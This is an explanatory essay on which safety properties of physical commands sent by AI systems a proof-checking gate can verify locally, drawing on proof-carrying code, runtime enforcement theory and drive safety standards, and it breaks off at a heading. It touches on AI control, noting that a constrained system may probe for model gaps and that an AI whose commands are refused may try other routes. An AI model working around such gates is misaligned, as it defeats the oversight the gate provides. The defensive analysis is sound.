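# Which safety properties of physical commands can be checked locally

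## What it means to check a command locally

Robot arms, drones, pumps and laboratory machines carry out commands that set a speed, torque, position or dose, or that name an action such as "close the gripper". AI systems have begun to issue these commands. One family of AI safety proposals would place a gate between the AI system and the motor. The gate would let a command through only if it came with a mathematical proof that it follows the device's rules. Nobody would then need to trust or understand the AI system that sent the command.

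How much such a proof can cover depends on the information the gate has. Suppose a robot arm holds a blade. From the command and a description of the arm, the gate can establish that the blade will move no faster than 0.25 metres per second. This speed limit is a *local* property, meaning roughly that the gate can check it without information from beyond the device. Whether the blade will miss a person's finger is not a local property, because the command and the arm's joint readings don't show whether a finger or a carrot is under the blade.

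### Proofs that travel with programs

The idea of demanding a proof comes from operating systems. A kernel, the core program of an operating system, sometimes has to run code from an unvetted supplier. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that the receiver publish a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions on each. The supplier compiles the program and does the hard part, which is proving that it obeys the policy. The receiver checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further tests.

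The supplier and the receiver use the same procedure to compute a logical formula, the verification condition, from the machine code. If that formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy. The receiver computes the formula itself, so a supplier cannot substitute a valid proof of an easier statement. Code that an attacker has altered either fails the check or is still safe. Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. His filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the usual interpreted language, because he could hand-tune them in machine-level code and still prove them safe.

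The scheme works because finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one is mostly routine. For example, Linux currently lets users load small programs into the kernel after a built-in verifier has examined them, and the verifier tracks each number only as a range. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. If the first block takes $n$ bytes, the second starts at byte $n$ and has at most $800 - n$ bytes to fill, so it ends by byte 800. The verifier stores the second block's starting point and length as separate ranges, each "0 to 800", so it calculates a possible end at byte 1,600 and rejects a safe program. A 33-step proof supplied from outside restores the lost relation, $n + (800 - n) = 800$, and the kernel only has to check the steps.

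The existing checker for these Linux proofs ran to about 5,000 lines, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. For some steps, it accepted whatever conclusion the supplier had written down, and the team forged certificates that got unsafe programs past it. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof of correctness and runs 1.3 times faster, but its users must still trust the C compiler and the part of the kernel that generates the statement to be proved.

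### From programs to machines

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, applied the idea to autonomous systems, with reservations that still apply. Theorems, he wrote, "are only as good as the models they are based on", and a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for where the model is wrong. Physical machines also allow only probabilistic guarantees, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. As a fallback, he proposed that a system shut itself down whenever its environment left tightly specified bounds.

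Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted devices everywhere to require proofs. Their central term is the *provable contract*, meaning secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a physical action takes place. DNA synthesis machines would not operate, and drones would not fly, without a proof of safety. Necula's receiver checks a program once, before running it, but Tegmark and Omohundro also allow for checking each action in real time, which is the version that matters for commands. AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, which they expect to be tiny. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

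Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof, even though testing takes less effort, by appealing to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, then some way to violate it exists, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument is sound provided that someone has written down the right property. In an online discussion of the paper, *Provably safe AI*, one commenter considered an AI that refuses to help terrorists spread viruses, and objected that nobody can define "virus" formally, let alone "terrorist" or "help". Omohundro replied that coarse constraints suffice to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the earliest rules would probably be digital versions of existing ones, such as those for biohazard laboratories. The two positions are compatible, because only some rules translate into statements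 about a machine, and one has to examine each rule to find out whether it does.

Finding the proofs looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro counted fully automatic program verification among the things still missing. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds on language models that already find formal proofs at scale.

### What the gate receives and returns

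Ciliberto and colleagues designed their gate, the Airlock, for software agents that book hotels and make payments, but the same parts can be used to check commands to a motor. The gate holds a specification and a device model, which is a mathematical description of the device's geometry, dynamics, limits and reaction times. It receives a command, a proof and a reading of the device state, such as the positions and speeds of the joints. The gate itself uses everything except the proof to form the statement that needs proving, then checks whether the proof establishes it. It then passes the command on, refuses it, or replaces it with a safe stop. Because refusing a command can only prevent events, no gate of this sort can guarantee that the job gets done.

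The statement has to hold in every situation that the gate's information leaves open. Write $v$ for the reading, $C$ for the rules, and $D(u,s,s')$ for "the model allows state $s'$ to occur while the device carries out command $u$ from state $s$". Leaving aside delays, the core of what the sender must prove is

$$\forall s:\ \big(\text{View}(s)=v \,\wedge\, C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \forall s':\ \big(D(u,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

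In words, every state that can follow from a permitted state that fits the reading is also permitted. If the arm's sensors locate the blade only to within a millimetre, the proof must hold for every position in that range. Ciliberto and colleagues also require the model to allow at least one $s'$. Otherwise, a command for a speed higher than any in the arm's model would pass trivially, because there would be no modelled next states to check.

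A proof about the blade's position may no longer apply by the time the check finishes, because an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers 25 millimetres during a check that takes a tenth of a second. The Airlock therefore requires the proof to remain valid for a stated number of control steps after the reading, and it discards the request if the check takes longer.

Many gates don't use proofs. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), an operating system for robots directed by AI agents, has a component called SafetyGuard that determines whether each translated command is admissible. The system also needs a separate heartbeat monitor, because checking commands cannot detect a stalled process or a dropped network link. A forum post, *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible*, describes a small hardware prototype that sits between controller and motor and caps velocity, acceleration, effort and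 position, whatever commands the upstream software sends. Its designer says only that others should be able to rerun the tests of whether the caps hold, not that the prototype makes robots safe.

A gate can check a speed cap by comparing two numbers, so a proof adds nothing. Proofs are useful when a verdict takes substantial computation to reach, as with the 800-byte buffer, because they reduce how much of it the gate has to do. They do not supply facts about the world, so a theorem prover does not help a gate that lacks those facts.

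### What follows from the model

A proof shows only that the specification follows from the model, given the command and the reading. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrated this with an incident in October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because the designers had left the moon out of their model. Verification relates a program to a model, and no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. Smith also saw that this pushes designers to prove that a system will "raise this line level 3 volts", when people care whether it launches a missile only if the attack is real.

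*Proof-Carrying Contracts* splits the gap in two. *Fidelity* requires the recorded state to remain a valid description of the world over time. *Adequacy* requires every world that fits a permitted state to be safe in the sense people intended. Suppose the arm's base joint turns at 0.3 radians per second and the model puts the blade's tip at most 0.80 metres from the axis. The tip then moves at no more than $0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.24$ metres per second, so the command passes under the limit of 0.25. If someone has fitted a blade 5 centimetres longer, the tip can move at 0.255 metres per second, and fidelity fails because the proof, though valid, describes a different arm. Even with the right blade fitted, a sharp edge moving at 0.24 metres per second can cut a hand open, so the speed limit is inadequate as a rule against cutting people.

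*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines its guarantee in terms of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the guarantee holds with respect to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research aim and calls them challenging to construct. Modelling one robot arm is a much smaller task, which is much of the appeal of local checks.

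### The definition of a local property

Whether a property holds may depend on the device model $M$, the command $u$, the device state $x$, the history $h$ of earlier commands and states, the surroundings $e$ and the purpose $p$. The surroundings are everything outside the device that affects whether its action does harm. The purpose is what the person or AI system behind the command is trying to bring about. Write $\varphi(M,u,x,h,e,p)$ for the verdict, true or false. The property is local if, for every fixed $M$, $u$ and $x$,

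$$\varphi(M,u,x,h,e,p)=\varphi(M,u,x,h',e',p')$$

for all histories, surroundings and purposes that can occur together with them. Put less formally, once the command, the device model and the device state are fixed, the verdict is the same in every possible surrounding and for every purpose.

A property is not local if there are two situations in which the gate receives identical inputs but the property holds in only one. Cutting a carrot and cutting a finger are such a pair. Even with faster hardware or a cleverer proof, a gate that returns the same result for the same inputs must either allow both cuts or refuse both.

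The definition has a precursor in distributed computing theory. In *How Processes Learn* (1985), Chandy and Misra treat two runs as equivalent for a process if it goes through the same events in both. The process "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every run equivalent to the actual one, and is "sure" of the fact if it knows either the fact or its negation. In these terms, a property is local if the gate is sure of it in every situation. However, their model assumes that a process retains its whole history, which a gate without memory does not, so history needs separate treatment.

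Chandy and Misra's terms also help show that a gate can enforce some non-local properties by approving only commands that are harmless in all surroundings. For example, "the arm does not drive the blade into a hand" is not a local property, but it can be proved for the command "hold still", because it is true whatever lies under the blade, as long as the arm obeys. Such a gate also refuses many cuts that would have been harmless.

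### Five levels of information

Some properties need more information to check than others. Each row of the table adds one input to those in the rows above it.

| Level | Information added | Question about the arm with the blade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The command, with the device model | How fast will the blade move? |
| 2 | The device state | How near the wall will it come? |
| 3 | The history of commands | How many passes has it made? |
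| 4 | The surroundings | What lies under the blade? |
| 5 | The purpose | Why make the cut? |

A property belongs to the lowest level at which the information accumulated up to that level is always enough to decide whether a command satisfies it. The local properties are those at levels 1 and 2.

The speed calculation above used the arm's greatest possible reach, so its result holds for any posture and needs no sensor reading. Checking the distance to the wall does need one, because "move 0.20 metres towards the wall" is fine from 0.30 metres away but causes a collision from 0.15 metres. The wall in this calculation is a plane whose coordinates someone has entered in the device model. The actual wall belongs to the surroundings, and a builder may have moved it since then.

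To see why the number of passes matters, suppose the blade presses with a constant force, cuts a millimetre deeper on each pass and lifts back to the same posture before the next command. If the board is 5 millimetres thick, the sixth command cuts into the table, even though the command and the joint readings when it arrives are identical to those for the first. A gate that counts passes can stop this without a sensor that observes the surroundings, which is why history comes before the surroundings in the order.

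Counting cannot establish what is under the blade. The gate would need a camera, a force sensor or a person's report, and every proof would then depend on that source being correct. *Provably safe systems* lists provably reliable sensors among its unsolved challenge problems.

A camera does not help determine a command's purpose. An incision that begins an operation and one ordered to injure the patient can match in speed, position, number of strokes and the tissue under the blade. The difference lies in the intent of whoever sent the command, and whether devices that demand proofs could stop serious misuse depends largely on that difference.

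## Which properties a gate can enforce by refusing commands

A gate that can only refuse commands can enforce only some rules, even with perfect information. It can keep a blade below 0.25 metres per second, but it cannot make an arm return to its parking position or an airbag inflate. Computer scientists worked out which rules such a gate can enforce by studying programs, and most of their results also apply to machines. The main exception arises because a program halts when its next instruction does not run, whereas an arm keeps moving for a while.

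### Safety and liveness

A rule about behaviour over time divides the possible *traces*, or sequences of commands and states, into those that comply and those that don't. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, therefore treat a property as a set of traces. They make every trace infinite by repeating the last state forever if a run ends.

A *safety property* $P$ is one for which every trace $\sigma$ outside $P$ satisfies

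$$\exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the trace and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. In words, every violating trace has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. Once the blade has moved at 0.3 metres per second, nothing it does later will make it true that it never exceeded 0.25.

A *liveness property* is one for which every finite trace $\alpha$ satisfies

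$$\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Consider the rule "the arm eventually returns home." No finite record can show that the arm has broken it, because the arm may still return however long it has been away.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, such as "the arm moves slowly until it reaches home, and it does reach home". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To split this rule, let $S$ contain every trace whose finite prefixes can all be extended to compliant traces. These are the traces with no fast movement before the arm reaches home, including those in which it moves slowly forever without arriving. Then let $L$ contain the compliant traces and every trace outside $S$. For the arm, $L$ is the property "at some point it reaches home or moves fast".

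Every trace in both $S$ and $L$ is compliant, because the only noncompliant traces in $L$ are outside $S$. $S$ is a safety property because any trace that violates it does so at a definite point, and no continuation can undo the violation. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in $L$. If a finite trace has a compliant continuation, that continuation is in $L$. If it has none, it has already violated $S$, so all its continuations are in $L$.

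A rule-writer can use the split to find the part of a rule that a gate might enforce, but only by applying it to the whole rule. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, provided the system has at least two states. For example, the speed limit is equivalent to the conjunction of "the blade never exceeds the limit, or it eventually stands still forever" and "the blade never exceeds the limit, or it eventually keeps moving forever". Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy either clause, so a designer who examined the clauses one at a time would find nothing for a gate to enforce.

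### Gates that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the simplest kind of enforcer, the *security automaton*. It has a set of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. Before the program takes a step, the automaton checks whether a transition from its current state matches that step. If one does, the automaton updates its state and allows the step. Otherwise it terminates the program. The rule "send no messages after reading a file" needs only two states. The first permits every step, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second, which permits every step except sending a message.

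Such an automaton can enforce only safety properties. It has no access to future steps, and the program may end at any moment, so it can't accept behaviour that breaks the rule now on the grounds that later steps might correct it. It must also reject a violating run after finitely many steps, or it would never reject it. A rule that fits both constraints is a safety property. Schneider's example of a rule that doesn't fit is that a seller who has taken payment must deliver the service. An automaton can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, a gate could refuse an arm every movement except those towards home, but the arm might then stay still forever.

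*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that automata that can only halt a program enforce exactly those safety properties for which a computer can decide whether any given finite trace complies, and for which the empty trace complies, meaning that doing nothing is acceptable. The second condition excludes only one computable safety property, the one that forbids every trace. This exclusion is a technicality for programs, but the condition matters for machines that can do harm by doing nothing.

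### Gates that can hold commands back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, had already described a more capable enforcer. An *edit automaton* can suppress an action while the program carries on, and it can insert actions that the program never requested. Its power comes mainly from withholding a series of actions while the program behaves as if they had gone through, then releasing them once the whole series complies.

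In this way, an edit automaton can enforce some liveness properties. One example from the 2005 paper is that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton holds back every action until the program requests the audit. If the program never requests it, nothing happens, which also complies. The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal* properties, for which an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. "Every valve that opens eventually closes" is not an infinite renewal property. If several valves take turns so that at least one is always open, the whole trace can comply even though no prefix complies after the first valve opens, so the automaton would hold everything back forever.

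Withholding commands makes little sense for an arm. To enforce "every excursion ends at home", a gate would have to store the movement commands until the homing command arrived and then play them all back. Meanwhile, the sender would be steering by joint readings that never changed, and someone might step into the arm's path before the playback. Ligatti and colleagues point out the same problem with email, because a monitor cannot pretend to send a message and then wait for the reply. They add that an action whose effect depends on its timing may behave differently when the monitor releases it later.

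Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, turned this objection into a theorem about gates for AI agents that send emails and move money. Consider the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate must instead decide before each irreversible action. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a sequence that would have complied. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a property exactly when it is a safety property, at least one trace satisfies it, and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognise the histories the property permits. Allowing the gate to substitute another action for the one proposed doesn't enlarge the set of properties it can enforce.

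The 2003 paper similarly shows that if every compliant action must go through before the program takes its next step, the power to suppress and insert actions adds nothing, and all the automata enforce exactly the safety properties. There is an exception when the program cannot attempt every sequence of actions. For example, if someone has proved that the upstream software always follows "open valve" with "close valve", a gate can pass "open valve" under a rule that requires both, because the proof guarantees the "close valve" command, which the gate cannot force by refusing commands.

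### Rules that no observer can settle

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and reports whether a property has been violated or satisfied. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, use the standard kind with three verdicts: "satisfied" if every continuation complies, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. A property is *monitorable* if, after any finite trace $u$, some finite continuation $v$ would settle the verdict:

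$$\forall u\ \exists v:\ \big(\forall\beta:\ uv\beta\in P\big)\ \text{ or }\ \big(\forall\beta:\ uv\beta\notin P\big).$$

"The arm eventually returns home" is monitorable because, from any point, the arm could still come home and the monitor would then report "satisfied", although it could never report "violated". A monitor for the speed limit could report "violated" but never "satisfied".

The rule "the arm recalibrates infinitely often" is not monitorable. In temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, it is written $\mathbf{GF}\,r$, meaning that at every moment another recalibration $r$ still lies ahead. After any finite trace, even one with a thousand recalibrations, the arm could still satisfy the rule by recalibrating at every later step or violate it by never recalibrating again. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses these two continuations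 to show that no finite trace can settle such a formula.

Sometimes it becomes clear only partway through a run that a monitor can never reach a verdict on a rule. Ferrando and Cardoso give an example in which the first event determines whether the rest of the rule is "this happens eventually" or "this happens infinitely often". Their monitor detects when it is in the second case, where no verdict is possible, and stops. This frees memory on a machine such as an inspection rover in a nuclear plant. Whether a verdict is possible also depends on which continuations count. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, counts only those that a model of the system can produce. If the device model guarantees a recalibration every night, the verdict on the recalibration rule is "satisfied" from the start, but that verdict only restates an assumption of the model.

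Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) observe in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that researchers still use competing definitions of monitorability. They study channels that lose, reorder or corrupt readings. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, for example, sometimes arrive out of order. Different rules tolerate different faults. A lost reading can hide a moment when the blade was too fast but cannot create a false violation, whereas a corrupted reading can do either. Swapping two readings doesn't affect the verdict on a speed limit, but it can reverse the verdict on "the laser turns on only after the door closes".

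### Deadlines

An engineer would normally replace "infinitely often" with a deadline, such as "the arm recalibrates at least every eight hours". This is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as eight hours pass without a recalibration, but a gate that can only refuse commands cannot enforce it.

The requirement that an airbag fire within 30 milliseconds of a crash is formally a safety property, because once the time has passed without firing, no later event can repair the violation. But a monitor can't enforce the deadline by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider noticed the same problem with a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. When he restated the limit in program steps, halting could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

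*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating the events that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. If a clock ticks every millisecond, a trace with a crash and 30 ticks without firing still complies, since the airbag might fire before the next tick. The violation becomes final only at the 31st tick, which the gate cannot prevent. In general, refusing commands can enforce a rule only if, in every violating trace, the event that makes the violation final is one the gate can prevent.

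Basin and colleagues contrast a rule of this kind with "no login for three time units after a failure", which an enforcer can secure by refusing logins until the three units have passed. The recalibration rule can take the same form if it is written as "no cutting command more than eight hours after the last recalibration". This rule lets an arm stay uncalibrated indefinitely if it doesn't cut, which is probably what the engineer wanted. Software can check whether a rule is enforceable before anyone builds the gate. Basin and colleagues prove that this question is decidable for rules that a finite automaton can express, but undecidable for some richer languages.

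No such rewording helps with the airbag, because the harm comes from the airbag not firing. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort events by whether an enforcer can suppress them, insert them, do both, or only observe them. A gate on the line between a controller and an airbag can suppress the firing signal but can only observe the crash. To enforce the deadline, it would also need to be able to insert the signal, which requires a crash sensor and a connection to the igniter. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) makes the equivalent point about data protection, that an enforcer can cause personal data to be deleted only if the system gives it an interface for deleting.

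Insertion is feasible on industrial machinery. Programmable logic controllers, the computers that run pumps and valves in factories, repeat a cycle of reading sensors, computing and setting outputs. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) attaches edit automata to these controllers. The automata can insert actions at the end of a cycle when the controller has failed to act correctly. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds, a crash just after one reading would show up in the next, and the inserted signal to fire the airbag would go out within 20 milliseconds of the crash. However, the monitor would then be a second airbag controller, and a false alarm from its sensor would fire the airbag in normal traffic.

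The table applies these distinctions to eight requirements. Its last column assumes that the gate has the information it needs and that the device follows commands.

| Requirement | Type | Verdict a monitor can reach | Can refusals enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blade never exceeds 0.25 m/s | Safety | Violated | Yes |
| The tool never enters the keep-out zone | Safety | Violated | Yes, if the gate acts while the arm can still stop outside |
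| No cutting command comes more than 8 hours after the last recalibration | Safety | Violated | Yes |
| The arm moves slowly until it reaches home, and it does reach home | Mixed | Either | Only the slow movement |
| The arm eventually returns home | Liveness | Satisfied | No |
| The arm recalibrates infinitely often | Liveness | Neither | No |
| The airbag fires within 30 ms of a crash | Safety | Violated | No, because the clock runs on |
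| The ventilator never pauses for more than 10 s | Safety | Violated | No, because refusals cause pauses |

### Refusing a command to a moving machine

In Ray's model, a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. That is reasonable for a bank transfer but not for a moving arm. Suppose an arm moves at 0.25 metres per second towards a keep-out zone and needs 40 millimetres to stop, a distance that depends on its speed, brakes and reaction time. If the first command the gate refuses is the one that would carry the tool over the boundary, the tool ends up almost 40 millimetres inside the zone.

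The definition of a safety property allows for this. It requires a finite stretch of trace after which every continuation is bad. If only physically possible continuations count, and the arm can avoid crossing the boundary only by braking, its point of no return lies 40 millimetres before the boundary. The gate has to refuse the command that would take the arm past that point.

To do so, it needs a stricter condition than the rule itself. Let $R$ be the set of states that comply with the rule, and let $K$ be the set of states from which the device can carry out a safe stop without ever leaving $R$. With $D(u,s,s')$ again standing for the transitions that the device model allows, the gate passes command $u$ only if

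$$\forall s':\ D(u,s,s') \Rightarrow s' \in K.$$

If the device starts in $K$, every command the gate passes keeps it there. When the gate refuses a command, the device makes its stop, which by definition stays within $R$. With one command every 10 milliseconds, the arm moves 2.5 millimetres per command, so the gate can let it continue at full speed from 43 millimetres away but must refuse at 42, from where the arm stops 2 millimetres short of the zone. Because the gate relies only on the stop, it also refuses some approaches in which the arm could have swerved to safety.

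This scheme requires the gate to start the stop itself, so even a gate that otherwise only refuses commands must be able to issue a stop. It must also treat a missing command as a refused one, or the arm will keep going when the sender crashes halfway through a movement. One way to do this is to make each approved command expire after a single cycle, so that the stop begins unless a new approval arrives in time.

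The stop must end in a *safe state*, a condition the device can hold without causing the harm in question. An arm on a bench is usually safe at a standstill, but it should not hold its position if it has pinned someone's hand against the table. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls, so to stop safely it must land, which takes many commands and clear ground. Omohundro's fallback of automatic shutdown works only for machines that are safe when off.

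Refusals also affect what the sender does next, since an AI system whose commands keep failing may try another route, send smaller steps or repeat itself. Ray shows that when blocking changes later commands, records of ungated runs may not reveal how the gated system will trade safety against usefulness. A test log from a robot without a gate is therefore weak evidence of how often a gate would interfere with the robot's work.

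### A gate that refuses everything

If a machine starts at rest in a safe place, a gate that blocks every command keeps it below every speed limit and outside every keep-out zone. Schneider noted that an enforcer for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest possible rule permits nothing. Ligatti and colleagues therefore require both *soundness*, which means that whatever gets through complies, and *transparency*, which means that compliant behaviour gets through with its meaning intact. An automaton that outputs nothing is sound for every property they consider, but transparent only in trivial cases. Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. Ray's method for calibrating a fallible gate certifies a bound on the gate's risk of missing a violation, but sometimes only a gate that blocks everything meets the bound.

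Gates that require proofs are by design not fully transparent, because they refuse every command whose proof is missing or late, even if the command is safe. Ray measures this effect as the probability that the gate alters an action given that the action complied. A rate of one in a thousand is an annoyance for an arm that cuts carrots.

A ventilator that gives 15 breaths a minute delivers 21,600 a day, so the same rate would mean about 22 missed breaths. These might do little harm if they were spread over the day, but refusals are likely to cluster because their causes tend to persist. If a pressure sensor drifts until its readings no longer fit the device model, every proof that relies on those readings may fail, and the gate will refuse one breath after another. The patient would then suffocate without the ventilator violating the rules "never exceed the pressure limit" and "never exceed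 the volume limit".

Adding the rule "never pause for more than 10 seconds" makes a longer pause a violation of the specification, but it doesn't give the gate a way to prevent one. Suppose a command arrives without a valid proof 9.9 seconds after the last breath. If the gate refuses it, the pause becomes too long, but if the gate passes it, the pressure may be too high. The theory of halting automata excludes this case by requiring that doing nothing comply with the specification. To handle it, the gate would need a stored breath already proved safe and the authority to deliver it. Even that proof would hold only for certain patients, since a volume of air that suits an adult can injure a newborn's lungs.

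## Speed, torque and stopping limits built into motor drives

Many factory machines already have simple gates in their *drives*, the electronics that turn mains power into the currents that make a motor follow a speed or position command. In 2007 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published a standard for drives that also perform safety functions. The current edition, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), is usually called IEC 61800-5-2. It defines 17 functions, such as removing torque and limiting speed, which are the most widely standardised local checks on moving machines. These functions use measurements of the motor and limits that an engineer has entered in advance.

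Most of the drive functions measure what the motor does, whereas a gate that demands proofs examines a command before the motor acts on it. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, explain that ordinary control electronics still run the motor, while a separate monitoring circuit intervenes when a measurement crosses a limit. This catches faults that no check of the command could catch, such as a drive running at 1 metre per second after receiving a command for 0.2 metres per second. However, the circuit reacts only after the motor has broken the limit.

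### Removing torque

Most of the other functions fall back on *Safe Torque Off* (STO), which does not measure or compare anything itself. When a signal requests STO, or when another function detects a violation, the drive stops supplying any power that could make the motor produce force.

A typical drive converts alternating current from the mains into direct current. Six transistors then turn this back into alternating current at the frequency the motor needs. Each of the motor's three terminals has an upper transistor, which connects it to the positive side of the direct-current supply, and a lower one, which connects it to the negative side. A microprocessor sends firing pulses that switch the transistors on and off in a changing pattern, so that the magnetic field inside the motor rotates and pulls the rotor round with it.

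STO blocks the pulses between the microprocessor and the transistors. In many drives, these pulses pass through optocouplers, components that carry a signal across an insulating gap as light. Once the drive cuts power to the optocouplers, no pulses get through, even if the microprocessor has crashed and keeps sending them. Some drives have one cut-off for the three upper transistors and another for the three lower ones, and either is enough to stop the motor.

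If one upper transistor fails and conducts permanently, it connects its terminal to the positive side. The lower transistors are all off, so current cannot return to the negative side and the motor produces no torque. GAMBICA's *Variable Speed Drives And the Functional Safety Of Machinery* (2019), a guide from a British trade association, adds that even several transistors stuck on cannot keep a motor turning, because rotation requires different pairs to conduct in sequence. Werner and colleagues rule out electrical interference or broken power components producing this sequence by chance. However, a fault at the control inputs could make the microprocessor generate a proper sequence and start the motor unexpectedly, so it matters that the block comes after the microprocessor.

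Two simultaneous failures can still move the motor a little. If an upper transistor at one terminal and a lower transistor at another both stick on, a steady current flows and creates a magnetic field in a fixed direction. The rotor turns to line up with this field and stops. Werner and colleagues put the largest possible jerk at 180 degrees divided by the number of pole pairs (a pole pair is one north and one south magnetic pole), so a motor with four pole pairs can jerk by 45 degrees. If the motor drives a screw that advances an axis 10 millimetres per turn, the axis moves 1.25 millimetres, which is usually harmless. But if the motor turns a milling cutter while someone is clamping it by hand, the jerk can injure their fingers, so the machine may also need a mechanical brake.

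Safe torque off (STO) does not protect against electric shock, because the motor terminals may still carry a high voltage. Electricians need a separate switch that isolates the machine from the mains.

### Controlled stops

A motor that loses torque coasts. *Safe Stop 1* (SS1) shortens the stop by braking the motor before activating STO. In the timed version, the drive starts a timer when it begins braking and activates STO when the timer runs out, without checking whether the motor is slowing down. In the ramp-monitored version, the drive repeatedly compares the measured speed with a limit that falls steadily towards zero. It activates STO immediately if the speed exceeds the limit, or otherwise when the motor has nearly stopped.

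The two versions behave very differently when the drive's controller is at fault. Suppose an axis is moving at 1 metre per second when SS1 begins, and the faulty controller accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared instead of braking. With a timer set to 0.3 seconds, the axis reaches 4 metres per second before STO removes the torque. A ramp check that reacts within 12 milliseconds removes the torque before the axis exceeds 1.12 metres per second. Werner and colleagues consider ramp monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons, because the drive must stop the drum quickly if it becomes unbalanced, and an unnoticed acceleration could tear it loose.

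*Safe Stop 2* (SS2) brakes in the same ways, but then keeps the motor powered and enters a *Safe Operating Stop* (SOS), in which the motor resists forces that would push it away from where it stopped. The drive compares the shaft's measured position with the stopping position and activates STO if they differ by more than a set amount. SS2 suits a machine tool whose operator has to measure a workpiece halfway through machining, because removing the power would lose the exact position.

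### Limits on speed, torque, acceleration and direction

*Safely Limited Speed* (SLS) normally becomes active when a signal requests it, for example when someone opens a guard door. The motor may be running above the limit at that moment, so the drive has to allow it time to slow down. Kollmorgen's *SLS (Safely Limited Speed)*, a manual page from a drive manufacturer, sets out the steps for one product:

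1. A safe input or a network message requests SLS.
2. The ordinary controller slows the motor. As an option, the drive checks the speed against a falling ramp in the meantime.
3. Monitoring of the final limit begins when a set time has passed or the ramp has reached the limit, or earlier if the motor is already slow enough.
4. The drive compares the measured speed, in either direction, with the limit.
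5. If the speed is too high, the drive activates STO. An engineer can choose SS1 or SS2 instead.

A wrong reading would make the check fail, so drives often measure speed twice. In the design Werner and colleagues describe, two sensors on the motor feed two processors, which compare their data and test themselves. Either processor can cut off the firing pulses on its own.

Limits on torque, acceleration, direction and position follow the same pattern. The table gives the measurement and comparison for torque, acceleration and direction. Violating a limit normally triggers a stop.

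| Function | What the drive measures | What counts as a violation | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely Limited Torque (SLT) | Motor torque | Torque above the limit | Limiting the closing force of a powered door |
| Safely Limited Acceleration (SLA) | Rate of change of speed | Speeding up or slowing down too sharply | Keeping liquid in an open vessel |
| Safe Direction (SDI) | Shaft position | More than a set distance in the forbidden direction | Preventing rollers from reversing and drawing in a hand |

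Stopping one axis by itself is not always best. In some machines, the drive only reports the violation, and a higher-level safety controller brakes all the axes together, according to *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a page from the safety equipment maker Pilz.

These checks limit the motor and only indirectly limit the tool, which is what people care about. With a screw that advances 10 millimetres per turn, an axis limit of 0.25 metres per second corresponds to a motor speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute. If a technician fits a screw that advances 20 millimetres per turn and leaves the setting unchanged, the axis can move at 0.5 metres per second without any alarm. The tool can also move faster than any single axis limit when several axes move together. On a machine with three perpendicular axes, each limited to 0.25 metres per second, the tool can move diagonally at $0.25\sqrt{3}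 \approx 0.43$ metres per second. To keep the tool below 0.25 metres per second with equal limits on all three axes, an engineer has to set each limit to about 0.144 metres per second. These calculations are still local, but they need a device model that covers more than the motor.

The standard does not supply the limits either. Werner and colleagues point out that no speed is safe on every machine. According to DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the permitted reduced speeds range from 10 to about 33 millimetres per second, depending on the industry and machine type.

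### How far an axis can exceed its limit

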